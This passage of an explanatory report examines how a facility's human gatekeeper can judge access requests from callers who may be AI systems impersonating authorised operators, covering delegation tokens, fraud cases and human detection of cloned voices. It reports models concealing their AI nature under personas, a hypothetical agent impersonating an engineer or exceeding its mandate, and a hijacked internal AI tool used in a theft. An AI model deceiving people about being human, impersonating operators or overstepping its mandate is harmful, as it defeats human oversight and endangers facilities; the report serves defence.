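# Human authority over access to a facility when the requester may be an AI impersonating an authorised operator

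## What an access decision is and who takes part in it

Access control means deciding who may enter a place or use a system, and enforcing that decision. Guards, locks, badges and login screens are all part of it. Until recently, an impostor had to be human, but AI systems can now impersonate a person in a telephone conversation. A human guarding an entrance may therefore have to decide on a request from an AI caller.

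Suppose a supervisor on night duty at a water-treatment plant gets a call from someone who gives the on-call engineer's name and reports a pump fault. The caller asks the supervisor to open the side gate and to allow a remote session into the control system, which would let the caller operate the equipment over a network. The supervisor can grant both requests from the desk. The caller may well be the engineer, but could also be another person or an AI system using the engineer's name.

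The facility is the plant and its control system. The engineer is an authorised operator, a person entitled to enter or operate the facility. The caller is the requester, who may be a human or a machine. A requester that falsely claims to be the engineer is committing impersonation. If an AI system openly called on the engineer's behalf, under a mandate the plant could check and withdraw, that would be delegation. The supervisor is the gatekeeper, the human who can grant or deny the request. A colleague who can only take a message is not a gatekeeper, and neither is a card reader, which applies a rule that people wrote earlier.

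### Five steps, each of which can fail

The supervisor's "yes" on the phone runs together five steps.

The caller first claims an identity. The claim proves nothing, but it determines what the supervisor checks, so a vague claim can undermine every later step. Suppose the plant employs two engineers with the surname Martin. One of them calls and gives only that surname, and the supervisor looks up the other's permissions. Nobody has lied and the later steps reveal no problem, but the supervisor is relying on the wrong engineer's permissions.

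The next step is authentication, which establishes that the requester is who or what it says it is. *Digital Identity Model*, part of the guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how this works online. A claimant shows that it controls an authenticator, which is or contains a secret, such as a password or a cryptographic key on a card. A verifier checks that the authenticator belongs to the account in question and that the account is still active. It passes a positive result to the relying party, the organisation whose service the claimant wants to use, which then opens the session. The same body can be both verifier and relying party, as the supervisor is at the plant. If the verifier mistakes an impostor for the engineer, everything else can still be in order. The engineer's permissions are real, the session opens as designed, and the pump may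 even be broken.

Authorisation is separate from proof of identity. It establishes that this requester may do this thing now. The caller could certainly be the engineer they claim to be, but have lost the right to enter when the utility suspended them that afternoon. Or the engineer may be allowed to work on pumps but not to have the side gate opened after dark.

The next step is admission, when somebody or something opens the way in. It can go wrong after a sound decision, as when the supervisor opens the gate for the engineer's van and a second vehicle follows it through. It can also happen without any decision. In July 2026 attackers reached programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, at water utilities in at least seven US states, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable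 Logic Controllers* (2026). The controllers were connected directly to the internet, so the attackers did not need to persuade a supervisor to let them in. They changed addresses and passwords, and the utilities could no longer monitor the equipment or, in some cases, control it. Some utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems attacked that month, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*.

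The last step determines what the admitted party can do. Harm can occur here even without an impostor. If an engineer asks to look at one pump and the session gives access to every pump and the chemical dosing, a mistake can cause damage that access limited to the request would have prevented. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* illustrates this with a water-treatment facility. An organisation assessing such a service has to consider each group of users separately (the technicians who run the plant, the auditors who inspect it, the administrators of the system) and ask what an intruder could do with that group's permissions. It also has to count harm to people who never log in, such as the citizens who drink the water. Similarly, the FBI and EPA found that the extent of the damage in the July attacks depended partly on whether a controller only monitored equipment or also controlled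 it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

### The two errors

A gatekeeper can be wrong in two ways, by letting in a requester they should have refused (a false admission) or by turning away one they should have let in (a false refusal).

Both terms depend on the facts, not on how carefully the supervisor decided. A supervisor who follows the procedure exactly but opens the session to an impostor has made a false admission. A supervisor who says "go ahead" without asking anything has made no error in this sense if the caller is the real engineer and the work is permitted, though not asking is a bad habit. A false admission can also involve a genuine caller, as when the supervisor lets the real engineer through a gate that the engineer may not use that night. Because the caller asked for two things, the supervisor can make one error about the session and the opposite error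 about the gate.

Access control has to account for two errors. A false admission may give a hostile party control of the plant, while a false refusal may keep out the only person who can repair a failing pump. NIST asks organisations to consider both the risks that an identity check could reduce and the risks that the check itself introduces, including unintended harm to people's access.

### How facilities control doors and sessions

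The common guide to door access for US federal agencies is the Interagency Security Committee's *Facility Access Control* (2020). The committee is made up of federal departments and agencies, and the Department of Homeland Security chairs it. Its guidance covers nonmilitary buildings of the federal executive branch, so it does not bind a town's water plant, but most of what it describes is ordinary practice at guarded sites.

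A guard usually checks an identity document to match a name against a list. An inclusion list names people the facility has approved in advance, and an exclusion list names people the guard should keep out. The committee considers document checks least effective when they are not part of an overall security strategy. This fits the five steps, in which the document helps with authentication and the list supplies the authorisation, so a guard who has only one of them must guess about the other step.

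Federal employees, and contractors who need routine access, carry a Personal Identity Verification card. To get one, the applicant appears in person, shows identification that includes a government photo ID, and goes through a fingerprint check of criminal records. An electronic system at the door then reads the card. How much more it demands depends on the area:

| Type of area | What the person must present |
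|---|---|
| Controlled (least restrictive) | Card |
| Limited (access often by role or group) | Card and PIN |
| Exclusion (access by individual authorisation only) | Card, PIN and a biometric such as a fingerprint |

These arrangements depend on someone keeping the records current. When an agency suspends or removes an employee, the committee wants the security office to know immediately so that staff can update the system. Facilities without electronic doors can give their guards a "Do Not Admit" roster instead.

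Visitors follow a different procedure. If a visitor's name is in the appointment book, the guard can telephone the agency's point of contact, who arranges access and an escort. In that case, the visitor does not need to show identification. Federal law does not require people to show identification to enter a federal facility, and a facility may choose to admit them without it, for instance to vote or apply for benefits.

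Most of this has an equivalent in remote sessions. NIST's catalogue of security controls has closely similar entries for doors and for remote maintenance. Under the door entry, which the Aerospace Corporation's *PE-3* reproduces, an organisation must verify each person's authorisation before granting access, control entrances with guards or devices, keep logs and escort visitors. Under *MA-4*, Tarleton State University's version of the remote entry, the person responsible for a system must approve and monitor remote maintenance, require strong authenticators for opening the session, keep records, and end the connection when the work is complete.

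In these schemes, people make much of the access decision long before anyone arrives. Somebody put the engineer's name on a list months ago, somebody else issued the card, and on most days the card reader at the door applies their decisions without human involvement. The night call differs because the caller asks a person to decide on the spot.

### Approving and watching

The phrase "approve and monitor" in the university's rule covers two jobs that are easily confused. An action that needs human approval doesn't happen until a person says yes, whereas a monitored action goes ahead while a person watches and can step in. Writers on automation often describe the human as "in the loop" in the first case and "on the loop" in the second.

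The quickest way to tell whether a supervisor approves sessions or only monitors them is to ask what happens when the supervisor does nothing. If the supervisor has left the desk, a caller who needs approval stays out, but a caller whose session opens automatically gets into the control system with nobody watching.

Approving and monitoring also require different judgements. The approver has to decide before the requester has done anything, from the claim and any supporting evidence. The monitor sees what the requester does, which is better evidence of intent, but has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, and act before the harm is done. For example, a command to stop a pump may take effect before the monitor has worked out what the command was.

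Monitoring a visitor properly is hard work even when the visitor is in plain sight. The Interagency Security Committee distinguishes three levels of escort. The lightest is for people such as a new employee whose card does not yet open the right door. At the middle level, someone continuously accompanies or monitors the visitor. For high-risk visitors, the escort stays within ten feet, keeps continuous visual and verbal control, and attends a briefing beforehand and a debriefing afterwards. Escorting is additional to approval, since the facility processes visitors who need an escort before it lets them in. The supervisor at the plant may have no escort arrangement for either request. Opening the side gate from a desk is an approval, but unless there is a camera on the gate or a colleague nearby, nobody monitors the visitor afterwards.

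### Why the gate and the session raise the same question

The caller asks for a door to be opened and for a network connection, and the gatekeeper has to settle the same questions about both requests: who is asking, whether that party may have this access now, and what it could do once inside. NIST wrote its digital identity guidelines for online services and does not specifically address physical access, but it notes that organisations can apply the same processes there where appropriate. Agencies already issue the federal identity card for access to both buildings and information systems.

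The equipment has been converging too. The Interagency Security Committee's *Security Convergence* (2022) classifies physical access control mechanisms, such as electronic locks, as operational technology, meaning programmable systems that monitor or change things in the physical world. Industrial control systems, such as pump controllers, belong to the same class. The committee warns that a successful attack in one environment could affect the other.

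An AI system without a body can use only one of the two entrances directly, the remote session, where it can read values and issue commands as a human engineer would. It cannot walk through the gate, but it may be able to get the gate opened for someone else. If the lock is on a network that the session can reach, granting the session may also give the system control of the gate. The system can also call a supervisor and ask for the gate to be opened. If the supervisor agrees, whoever is waiting outside can come in, whether or not that person knows who made the call.

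A person on site can in turn extend what a remote party can do. Some controllers have a physical key switch, and the FBI and EPA advise utilities to leave it in the "run" position, which blocks unauthorised changes to the controller's program. A remote party needs someone at the cabinet to turn the key, and that person may do it because a caller says the repair requires it.

The published guidance mostly covers human requesters. In NIST's guidelines, only a natural person can be the subject of a digital identity, and the guidelines do not explicitly address authentication between machines. The supervisor at the plant, however, cannot assume that the caller is human.

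## Impersonation, delegation and authorised use of AI

A supervisor who suspects that the caller is an AI system still does not know whether to open the session. The engineer may have asked an AI agent, a system that acts for somebody and chooses many of the steps itself, to make the call. The caller could also be an AI system using the engineer's name without the engineer's knowledge.

Impersonation means presenting oneself as an authorised operator without being that operator. A requester can do this without making an explicit claim, for instance by logging in with the engineer's password, since the system then records that the engineer is present. The definition applies regardless of motive or consent, so a colleague who uses the engineer's badge for convenience is impersonating the engineer, even if the engineer lent it to them. This is stricter than everyday usage, but the gatekeeper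 has good reason to be strict, because the supervisor falsely believes that the engineer is on site whether the badge was borrowed or stolen.

The definition does not cover a caller who poses as an invented technician the plant has never employed. Checking the staff list is enough to deal with that caller.

### Two separate questions

People often merge "is this an AI?" with "is this requester authorised?", but either answer to one can go with either answer to the other:

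| | Human | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | The engineer calls and asks for a session | The engineer's agent asks under its own name, with a mandate the plant can check |
| Impostor | A person calls and claims to be the engineer | An AI system calls and claims to be the engineer |

The supervisor wants to admit authorised requesters and refuse impostors, whether they are human or AI. A perfect AI detector would only separate the human requesters from the AI ones. The supervisor would still have to distinguish the engineer from a human impostor, and the engineer's authorised AI agent from an AI impostor.

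The table has no place for the suspended engineer, who is honest about who they are but no longer has the right to enter.

Establishing that an AI system is conducting the conversation would disprove a caller's claim to be the engineer in person. Establishing that the voice is synthetic is not enough, because a person can speak through a synthetic voice.

### Documented cases

On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over a fraud of about $129 million. According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), prosecutors say the men and their co-conspirators tricked employees into wiring money by imitating the voices or images of company executives and of attorneys at major law firms. Police in Spain and the United Kingdom arrested the three between June and September. US extradition requests are pending,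 and the charges are still allegations. The scheme targeted thousands of companies, according to the indictment as reported in CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*, and the victims included hospital systems in Missouri and California, a bank in Rhode Island and a pet food company in Florida.

The prosecutors' press release does not name the tools. The men may have used voice-changing software, which would make them human impostors, or an AI system may have done some of the talking. The distinction made little difference to the employee, because the caller was not the chief executive in either case.

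In October 2026, scammers left a Florida resident a voicemail in the cloned voice of an officer from the Osceola County sheriff's office. They also used the officer's picture. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*, calls the officer a sheriff, but the local report Cole cites refers to a sheriff's captain and describes the calls as a fake arrest-warrant scam. Cole also mentions a February case in which scammers cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner and a private bank then transferred $108 million.

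In all of these cases, people used AI to get money. None involved a request to enter a facility or an AI system that decided by itself to pose as someone. The July 2026 attacks on water utilities reached real control equipment, but the attackers did not have to deceive a gatekeeper. The fraud cases show convincing imitation of a person in authority, and the water utility attacks show an interest in industrial controls. The night call to the supervisor combines the two, which makes it plausible, but the fraud cases don't show how often such calls happen.

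US agencies are preparing for AI agents that act without instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, uses "super intelligence" where most people would write "AI", as do the prosecutors. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent compromises its operator's limits or human oversight by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. An agent that posed as an engineer to get past a human check would fit that definition if nobody had told it to do so. The document offers voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, and does not record attacks on plants.

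### How a token makes delegation visible

When software on a computer network asks for access on someone's behalf, it usually presents a token, a short, digitally signed record of the authority delegated to it. Many systems issue tokens under OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access without handing over a password.

Suppose the engineer wants an agent to examine a faulty pump. The engineer signs in to the utility's identity server and approves a list of permissions, and the agent proves its own identity to the same server. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats these as two distinct problems. The service has to know that the agent software is what it claims to be, and it has to know that a real user meant to delegate these permissions. The server then issues an "on-behalf-of" token, which the agent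 presents to the pump controls. An illustrative one might contain the following:

| Field | Example entry | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The utility's identity server | Who vouches for the other entries | Whether an attacker controls the server |
| Subject | The engineer's staff number | Whose authority the agent is using | Whether the engineer has since lost that authority |
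| Actor | The agent's own identifier | Which agent is acting | Whether somebody has altered or misled the agent |
| Audience | Pump control system | Where the token is valid | What else the agent can reach from there |
| Scope | Read and restart pump 3 | Which actions the mandate covers | Whether a restart is wise tonight |
| Validity | 22:00 to 23:00 | When the mandate ends | What changes within the hour |
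| Token number | A unique number | Which record to cancel | Who is presenting the token |
| Signature | A code made with the server's secret key | That nobody has changed the entries | Whether the entries were right to begin with |

A valid signature proves that the utility's server issued exactly this record. The pump controls can then log both the engineer's name and the agent's. If the agent had logged in with the engineer's password instead, the log would show only the engineer. An investigator could not tell which of them had restarted the pump, and the utility could not cut off the agent without also changing the engineer's password.

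Other publications address several of the gaps in the last column. A thief who copies a token may be able to use it as the agent would, unless the system makes the agent prove that it holds a matching key. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents stay fixed once the server has issued it. If the utility suspends the engineer at 22:20, the token will still name the engineer until 23:00, and the agent can go on working unless the pump controls check for cancellations. When an agent passes part of the job to another agent, the system may need several tokens nested inside one another. Ibrahim and Li want each handover to narrow the permissions.

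The actor field identifies an agent, but whoever runs the agent could have swapped the AI model inside it for a malicious one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the threats to agent identity. It notes that SPIFFE, an existing scheme for giving software a cryptographic identity, can confirm which machine or container is running but not which model.

A more basic problem is that an agent with a mandate may still be wrong to take a particular action under it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, argue that neither authentication nor delegation is enough to show that a particular request is authorised. They want each request to carry a proof that links the agent, the action, the equipment, the circumstances and the version of the policy that allows it. Their prototype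 implements part of this but omits the circumstances, which may matter most when the request is to operate a pump at night. Even a complete proof would not guarantee that the agent then does what it asked to do, a problem they leave open.

None of this helps much in a phone call, because a caller can read out a token number but the supervisor cannot check a signature by ear. An agent with a real mandate should submit its request through the plant's own system, where the supervisor can see both names.

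### Official work on agent identity

NIST has started on the problem but has not yet produced a worked example. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. They wanted access systems to distinguish agents from humans, and they asked the public how to handle authority when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone and how to tie an agent's identity to that of the human who approves its actions.

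NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November 2026. The notice still describes the demonstration project as planned. NIST staff have also begun a series of blog posts on the subject. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026) followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

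The February paper limits the first effort to agents inside an organisation, which has more control over them. That would cover an agent the utility had issued to its engineer. The paper leaves external agents from untrusted sources, such as an unknown AI caller at night, for later.

### Hard cases

To avoid night calls, an engineer might give an AI agent the plant password and tell it to handle pump alarms. When the agent logs in as the engineer, this is impersonation under the definition, even though the engineer has consented. It is probably the most common kind. South writes that agents often act indistinguishably from their users. Agents that operate a web browser or desktop by clicking and typing, as a person would, also bypass the controls that organisations build into software interfaces.

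When the engineer sits at the screen and decides on each command, the engineer is operating the plant through software, and can fairly object that the agent is a tool and that nobody accuses a person of impersonation for using a script. This objection is much weaker when the engineer is asleep and the agent chooses the commands. Some cases fall in between, such as an engineer who glances at the screen every ten minutes. A useful test is whether the statement "the engineer is in the session" would mislead the supervisor. If it would, the agent needs its own credentials. The plant should end the session and correct the engineer, but it has no reason to treat the episode as an attack.

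If the agent has its own token, with permission to read and restart pump 3, and tries to change the chlorine dose, it has exceeded its mandate but has not impersonated anyone. The pump controls can refuse the command because it is outside the token's scope. It is harder to stop the agent from restarting the pump when the engineer asked it only to look, because the token allows a restart. Ibrahim and Li observe that agents can come up with actions that nobody listed in advance, so the written scope will often differ from what the engineer had in mind. If the agent then telephoned the supervisor in the engineer's voice to get the restart approved, it would be impersonating the engineer, whatever its token allowed.

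Attackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 after months of infiltration, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). Binance says the attackers used a sham job interview and a tampered developer tool, and then Binance's own internal AI tool (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Reports differ on what the AI tool gave them. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) says it helped them reach the devices of the engineers who ran the wallets, while Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) says it gave them a route to the wallet systems themselves. Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake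 job interviews and internal AI tool used*).

The attackers posed as recruiters to deceive people, but if the AI tool acted with permissions that Binance had given it, it impersonated nobody and would have passed an identity check. Computer scientists call such a tool a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone without authority tricks into using its own legitimate authority. An attacker can do this to an AI agent by hiding instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. A security expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* likewise described the company's own AI tools as part of the attack. A gatekeeper who checks only an agent's identity would admit a hijacked one, so the defence has to come from checking individual requests and limiting what an admitted agent can access.

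In the last case, an engineer who has lost the ability to speak calls the plant through a synthetic voice, perhaps one modelled on recordings of their own. The requester is the authorised operator, so there is no impersonation. Software that flags synthetic speech could classify the call correctly and still lead the supervisor to wrongly refuse the request. The supervisor needs a check that this engineer can pass and that does not depend on how a caller sounds.

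### Asking the caller, and the duty to disclose

The supervisor could ask whether the caller is an AI. Article 50 of the EU AI Act is meant to make such disclosure normal by imposing transparency obligations on those who provide and deploy certain AI systems. *RealityTest* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of whether models admit to being AI, describes the duty as a mandate for AI systems to disclose that they are AI, and dates the article's entry into force to 2 August 2026. California has had a disclosure law since 2019.

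A duty to disclose that an agent is an AI gives the makers of legitimate agents a reason to build in that disclosure, and it may allow a court to punish someone who leaves it out. But an impostor already committing fraud has little reason to comply. The test results also suggest that the technology itself provides no dependable barrier.

*RealityTest* collected questions from 784 people in 49 countries, who wrote or recorded what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent. The text models disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of their answers, and the speech models in 10% to 57%. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model. When the researchers added one sentence telling the best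 performers never to say they were AI, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% without a role to below 5%.

These figures count only explicit admissions of being an AI. The study's graders, like those in the earlier *Disclosure By Design* (2026), separated evasive answers from outright claims to be human, so a disclosure rate of 10% does not mean that the model lied the other 90% of the time. A supervisor who gets an evasive answer at least learns that the caller avoided the question.

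AI models seem to disclose that they are AI less often when they are given a professional role, even without an instruction to hide it. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) found that models acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of responses under neutral instructions and in 36.2% when they had a professional role, as an AI system presented as an on-call engineer would. Adding a sentence that told the models to answer honestly about their true nature raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, but this helps only if the company deploying the agent wants it to be open. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, researchers told three models to keep up a human persona and then asked each of them five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times, and no model ever admitted to being AI.

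All these tests used models older than today's strongest, and newer ones may behave differently. But whoever runs an impostor chooses the model and writes its instructions, so an improvement in the average model would not protect the supervisor much.

It is still worth asking whether the caller is an AI, because the question takes only a few seconds and a "yes" is informative. It either shows that a claim to be the engineer was false or allows the caller to go on to say whose agent it is and under what mandate. A "no" should carry almost no weight, since the engineer and a well-instructed impostor would both give it. Only 31% of the responses in *RealityTest* contained a direct question about this, and the proportion was lowest in scenarios involving deception.

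### Should a facility refuse every AI requester?

A plant could avoid much of this by refusing all AI requesters. The rule is easy to teach and leaves a tired supervisor little to interpret. It also suits the current state of the standards, because NIST's demonstration is still to come and its first scope excludes external agents. Refusing agents access prevents a hijacked one from misusing it. A plant that admits agents may soon receive many more requests than its staff can consider properly, and South warns that people who face thousands of authorisation requests will start approving them by reflex.

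The rule's main weakness is that the plant cannot enforce it against impostors. Ramil and colleagues write that current identity systems are not equipped to distinguish AI agents from humans verifiably, and supervisors cannot reliably do so by listening to the caller. The rule therefore stops agents that identify themselves, but not AI impostors that claim to be human, or human impostors. It may also lead an engineer who cannot get credentials for an agent to lend it a password, which would put an undeclared agent in the utility's controls under the engineer's name. If supervisors apply the rule based on how callers sound, they will also refuse the engineer with the synthetic voice.

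The case for the rule seems strong for telephone requests. An agent with a genuine mandate loses little by having to use the plant's own system, and the supervisor avoids a judgement that nobody can make well over the phone. For remote sessions, a narrower rule is better, under which the plant refuses any agent to which it has not itself issued an identity and a limited mandate. A plant that cannot issue these should refuse all agents until it can. A caller who says "I am human, I am the engineer" satisfies neither rule, and the supervisor still has to check.

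## Whether people can recognise an impostor by voice, face or conversation

Recognition means judging identity from voice, face, manner or conversation. It takes no equipment and works well among colleagues every day. Most supervisors would start by listening, because they have spoken to the real engineer many times and expect an impostor to sound wrong. But telling staff to stay alert only helps if an attentive person will notice a fake.

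The supervisor can listen for whether the voice is the engineer's and whether it is human. Researchers test these judgements separately because a listener can get one right and the other wrong. A clone, which is a synthetic voice built from recordings of a particular person, may sound just like the engineer but slightly artificial. A human stranger's voice sounds natural without resembling the engineer's.

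### Voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. One group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both, without knowing that some of the voices were synthetic. When a pair contained a clone and a real recording of the person it copied, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. Another 300 listeners heard single clips and decided whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, when guessing would have given 50%.

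Listeners sometimes fail to match even two real recordings of one speaker, so the 80% should be compared with that baseline. In the first version of the paper, released under the same title (Barrington and Farid, 2024), listeners on average judged two real recordings of one speaker to be the same person 92.0% of the time, and a real recording and a clone 79.8% of the time. The published version gives only medians for this task, which are 100% and 83.3% respectively. A supervisor who thinks "that's the engineer's voice" therefore has only weak evidence that the engineer is speaking, since a clone produces that reaction almost as often as the engineer does.

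The results on whether listeners can tell if a voice is human are no more encouraging. A supervisor who performed like these listeners and hung up on everyone who sounded artificial would turn away about a third of genuine callers and accept about four in ten cloned voices.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), a study from Queen Mary University of London and University College London, found that listeners were even less able to tell cloned voices from real ones. Fifty listeners heard 40 human voices and 40 clones of those voices, each reading one sentence. They judged the clones to be human 58% of the time and the real voices 62% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. When 50 new listeners heard the same clips mixed with other synthetic voices, the figures were 70% and 72%. Listeners did much better with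 synthetic voices that were not modelled on a specific person, calling only about 40% of those human, but an impostor posing as the engineer would want a clone. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, so listeners lacked some cues that a real call might offer.

Both studies used 2024 technology. Lavan and colleagues collected their data in October 2024, with clones made from about four minutes of speech per person. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) used a newer commercial system, Cartesia Sonic 3, and collected judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners matched a clone to its source 59% of the time, and matched two real recordings of the same speaker 69% of the time. The real recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, and a person's voice varies between occasions. The gap between real and cloned voices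 was about 10 percentage points, close to the 12 points in the earlier study, so the 59% figure is not by itself good evidence that clones have become less convincing.

| What listeners decided | Study | Real voice | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Same speaker" as another real recording | Barrington and Farid | 92.0% | 79.8% |
| "Same speaker" as another real recording | Tang and Groh | 69% | 59% |
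| "Human" | Barrington and colleagues | 67.4% | 39.2% |
| "Human" | Lavan and colleagues, first test | 62% | 58% |
| "Human" | Lavan and colleagues, repeat | 72% | 70% |

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could tell human from synthetic voices reading short openings for four kinds of phone scam. The 22 participants classified only 37.5% of the 16 clips correctly, which is worse than guessing, and were often fairly confident when they were wrong. They relied on pauses, filler words and cadence, but the scripts for both kinds of speaker contained the same "uh" and "um", so the filler words were useless for telling them apart. The study used only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, so the low score may partly reflect those particular voices. People may well sound artificial when they read scripted hesitations aloud.

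### Faces

A person who arrives at the gate may show a photo badge. Comparing a face with a photo feels easier than judging a voice on the phone, but people who do it for a living still make mistakes. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of 30 officers at their desks in the Sydney passport office. Students came to the desks one at a time, and the officer had ten seconds to decide whether a photo on a laptop showed that student or another who looked similar. The officers accepted 14% of the wrong photos and rejected 6% of the right ones.

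Apart from the time limit, the test was easier than real work in several ways. The photos were only a few days old, but a badge photo may be years old. The researchers had to pick each lookalike from a small, varied group of students, whereas a real impostor can look for a badge whose owner resembles them or change their appearance to fit the photo.

Passport officers with longer service were no more accurate than their newer colleagues. The group averaged more than eight years in the job, yet scored 79.2% on a standard face-matching test, against 81.3% for the general population. White and colleagues suggest that officers learn little from experience because they rarely find out whether a decision was right. A plant supervisor may likewise never hear about an impostor who got in and left unnoticed.

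These results apply to unfamiliar faces. People are extremely accurate at matching faces they know, so a guard who has worked beside the engineer for years is in a much better position than a passport officer looking at a stranger. That advantage is greatest in person, because on a video call the face may be synthetic too. In their review of earlier work, Barrington and colleagues report that people do no better than chance at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones. For video, some studies found people only slightly better than chance, while a large study of fabricated political speeches found accuracy of 80% or more, though the speakers were well known to most viewers.

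#### When software suggests the match

A facility might use face-recognition software to compare faces and have a person check the result. That person can then be the least reliable part of the check. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, studied passport staff who use such software to catch people applying under a second name. For each applicant's photo, the software searched more than a million passport photos and returned the eight most similar faces. Staff had to decide whether the applicant was among them and, if so, pick out the matching face.

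The 24 staff who did these checks as part of their job got 48.1% of the lists right, and a comparison group of students and members of the public got 47.6%. The applicant was missing from half of the lists, so a person who always answered "not there" would have scored 50% but caught no fraud. Seven specialist examiners got 69.1% right.

The software influences the person checking its results in at least two ways. It fills the list with the people in a huge database who most resemble the applicant, and the better it is at finding similar faces, the harder it is for the reviewer to tell them from the applicant. A list of candidates also suggests that one of them may be the right answer, which can tempt a reviewer to choose the closest face. Such software usually ranks the candidates by similarity, which gives the reviewer a further hint. The researchers shuffled the faces, so their error rates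 don't include the effect of ranking, but they cite research on fingerprint examiners which reported that information from a matching system can bias even experts.

A guard comparing one visitor with one badge has a simpler job, and the 14% from the earlier study is a better guide to the guard's accuracy than the error rate for lists. But a suggestion can sway a gatekeeper even at a plant that has no face-recognition software. If the supervisor's phone displays the engineer's name, the supervisor expects the engineer before hearing a word and will probably listen for signs that the voice fits.

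### Conversation

Unlike the people in these experiments, the supervisor can ask questions. A few minutes of talk might expose a machine, but there is less evidence on live calls than on recordings. Bhatti and colleagues describe two systems that can conduct a scam by themselves. ViKing connects a language model to synthetic speech and a telephone line, and in controlled experiments it obtained sensitive information from people at substantial rates. ScamAgent keeps track of what has been said and pursues its goal over many turns.

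These projects show that an AI caller can keep a conversation going and achieve the attacker's goal. As Bhatti and colleagues point out, such work measures whether the attack succeeds. It doesn't show how many of the people called thought they were talking to a human. The telephone company O2 has used an AI agent, Daisy, to waste phone scammers' time by keeping them talking in character, and Lavan and colleagues call the performance convincing. But a scammer hoping for an easy victim is probably less suspicious than a supervisor deciding whether to open a control system.

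Keeping the caller talking may help somewhat. Listeners in Barrington and Farid's first version correctly judged whether a voice was real 82.7% of the time when clips lasted longer than 30 seconds, against 59.3% for short scripted ones. In a later preprint, Barrington, Cooper and Farid therefore suggest asking open-ended questions. They tested 30 more people but could not determine whether the improvement came from length or spontaneity. Longer clips also made listeners more likely to say that two clips came from the same person, in an analysis that combined real pairs with pairs containing a clone. A longer call may therefore make it easier to hear that a voice is artificial, but also make the voice seem more like the engineer's.

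#### Questions about shared memories

A supervisor who doubts the voice might ask about something the two of them did together, such as what went wrong the last time they repaired pump 3. How well this works depends on what the impostor has read. The repair is probably in the maintenance log, and complaints about it may be in emails or a group chat. An attacker with access to those could have an AI system search them while it makes small talk. The October 2026 theft from Binance followed months of infiltration, and an intruder who spent that long in a plant's files could learn who had worked together and on what.

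Memories that nobody wrote down are safer to ask about. A joke at lunch or the colour of a borrowed jacket will not be in the files, unless somebody posted a photograph. But the real engineer may have forgotten them too, particularly after being woken at three in the morning. An impostor can also avoid the question by saying there is no time to answer because the pump is overheating, and a real engineer who is irritated might say the same.

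The wording of a personal question also affects how easily an impostor can answer it. "How is Anna after her operation?" reveals two facts and can be answered with "much better, thanks". "Who was with us when the pump failed?" reveals less and requires a name.

None of the listening studies above let participants ask anything, so they provide no error rates for such questions. A specific, correct answer to a good question probably deserves more weight than a familiar voice, because the caller had to know something to give it. Asking the question moves the supervisor from recognition towards verification, which relies on something an impostor cannot supply. An improvised question about a memory is weak verification because the supervisor can only guess what the impostor knows.

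### Familiarity, training and detection software

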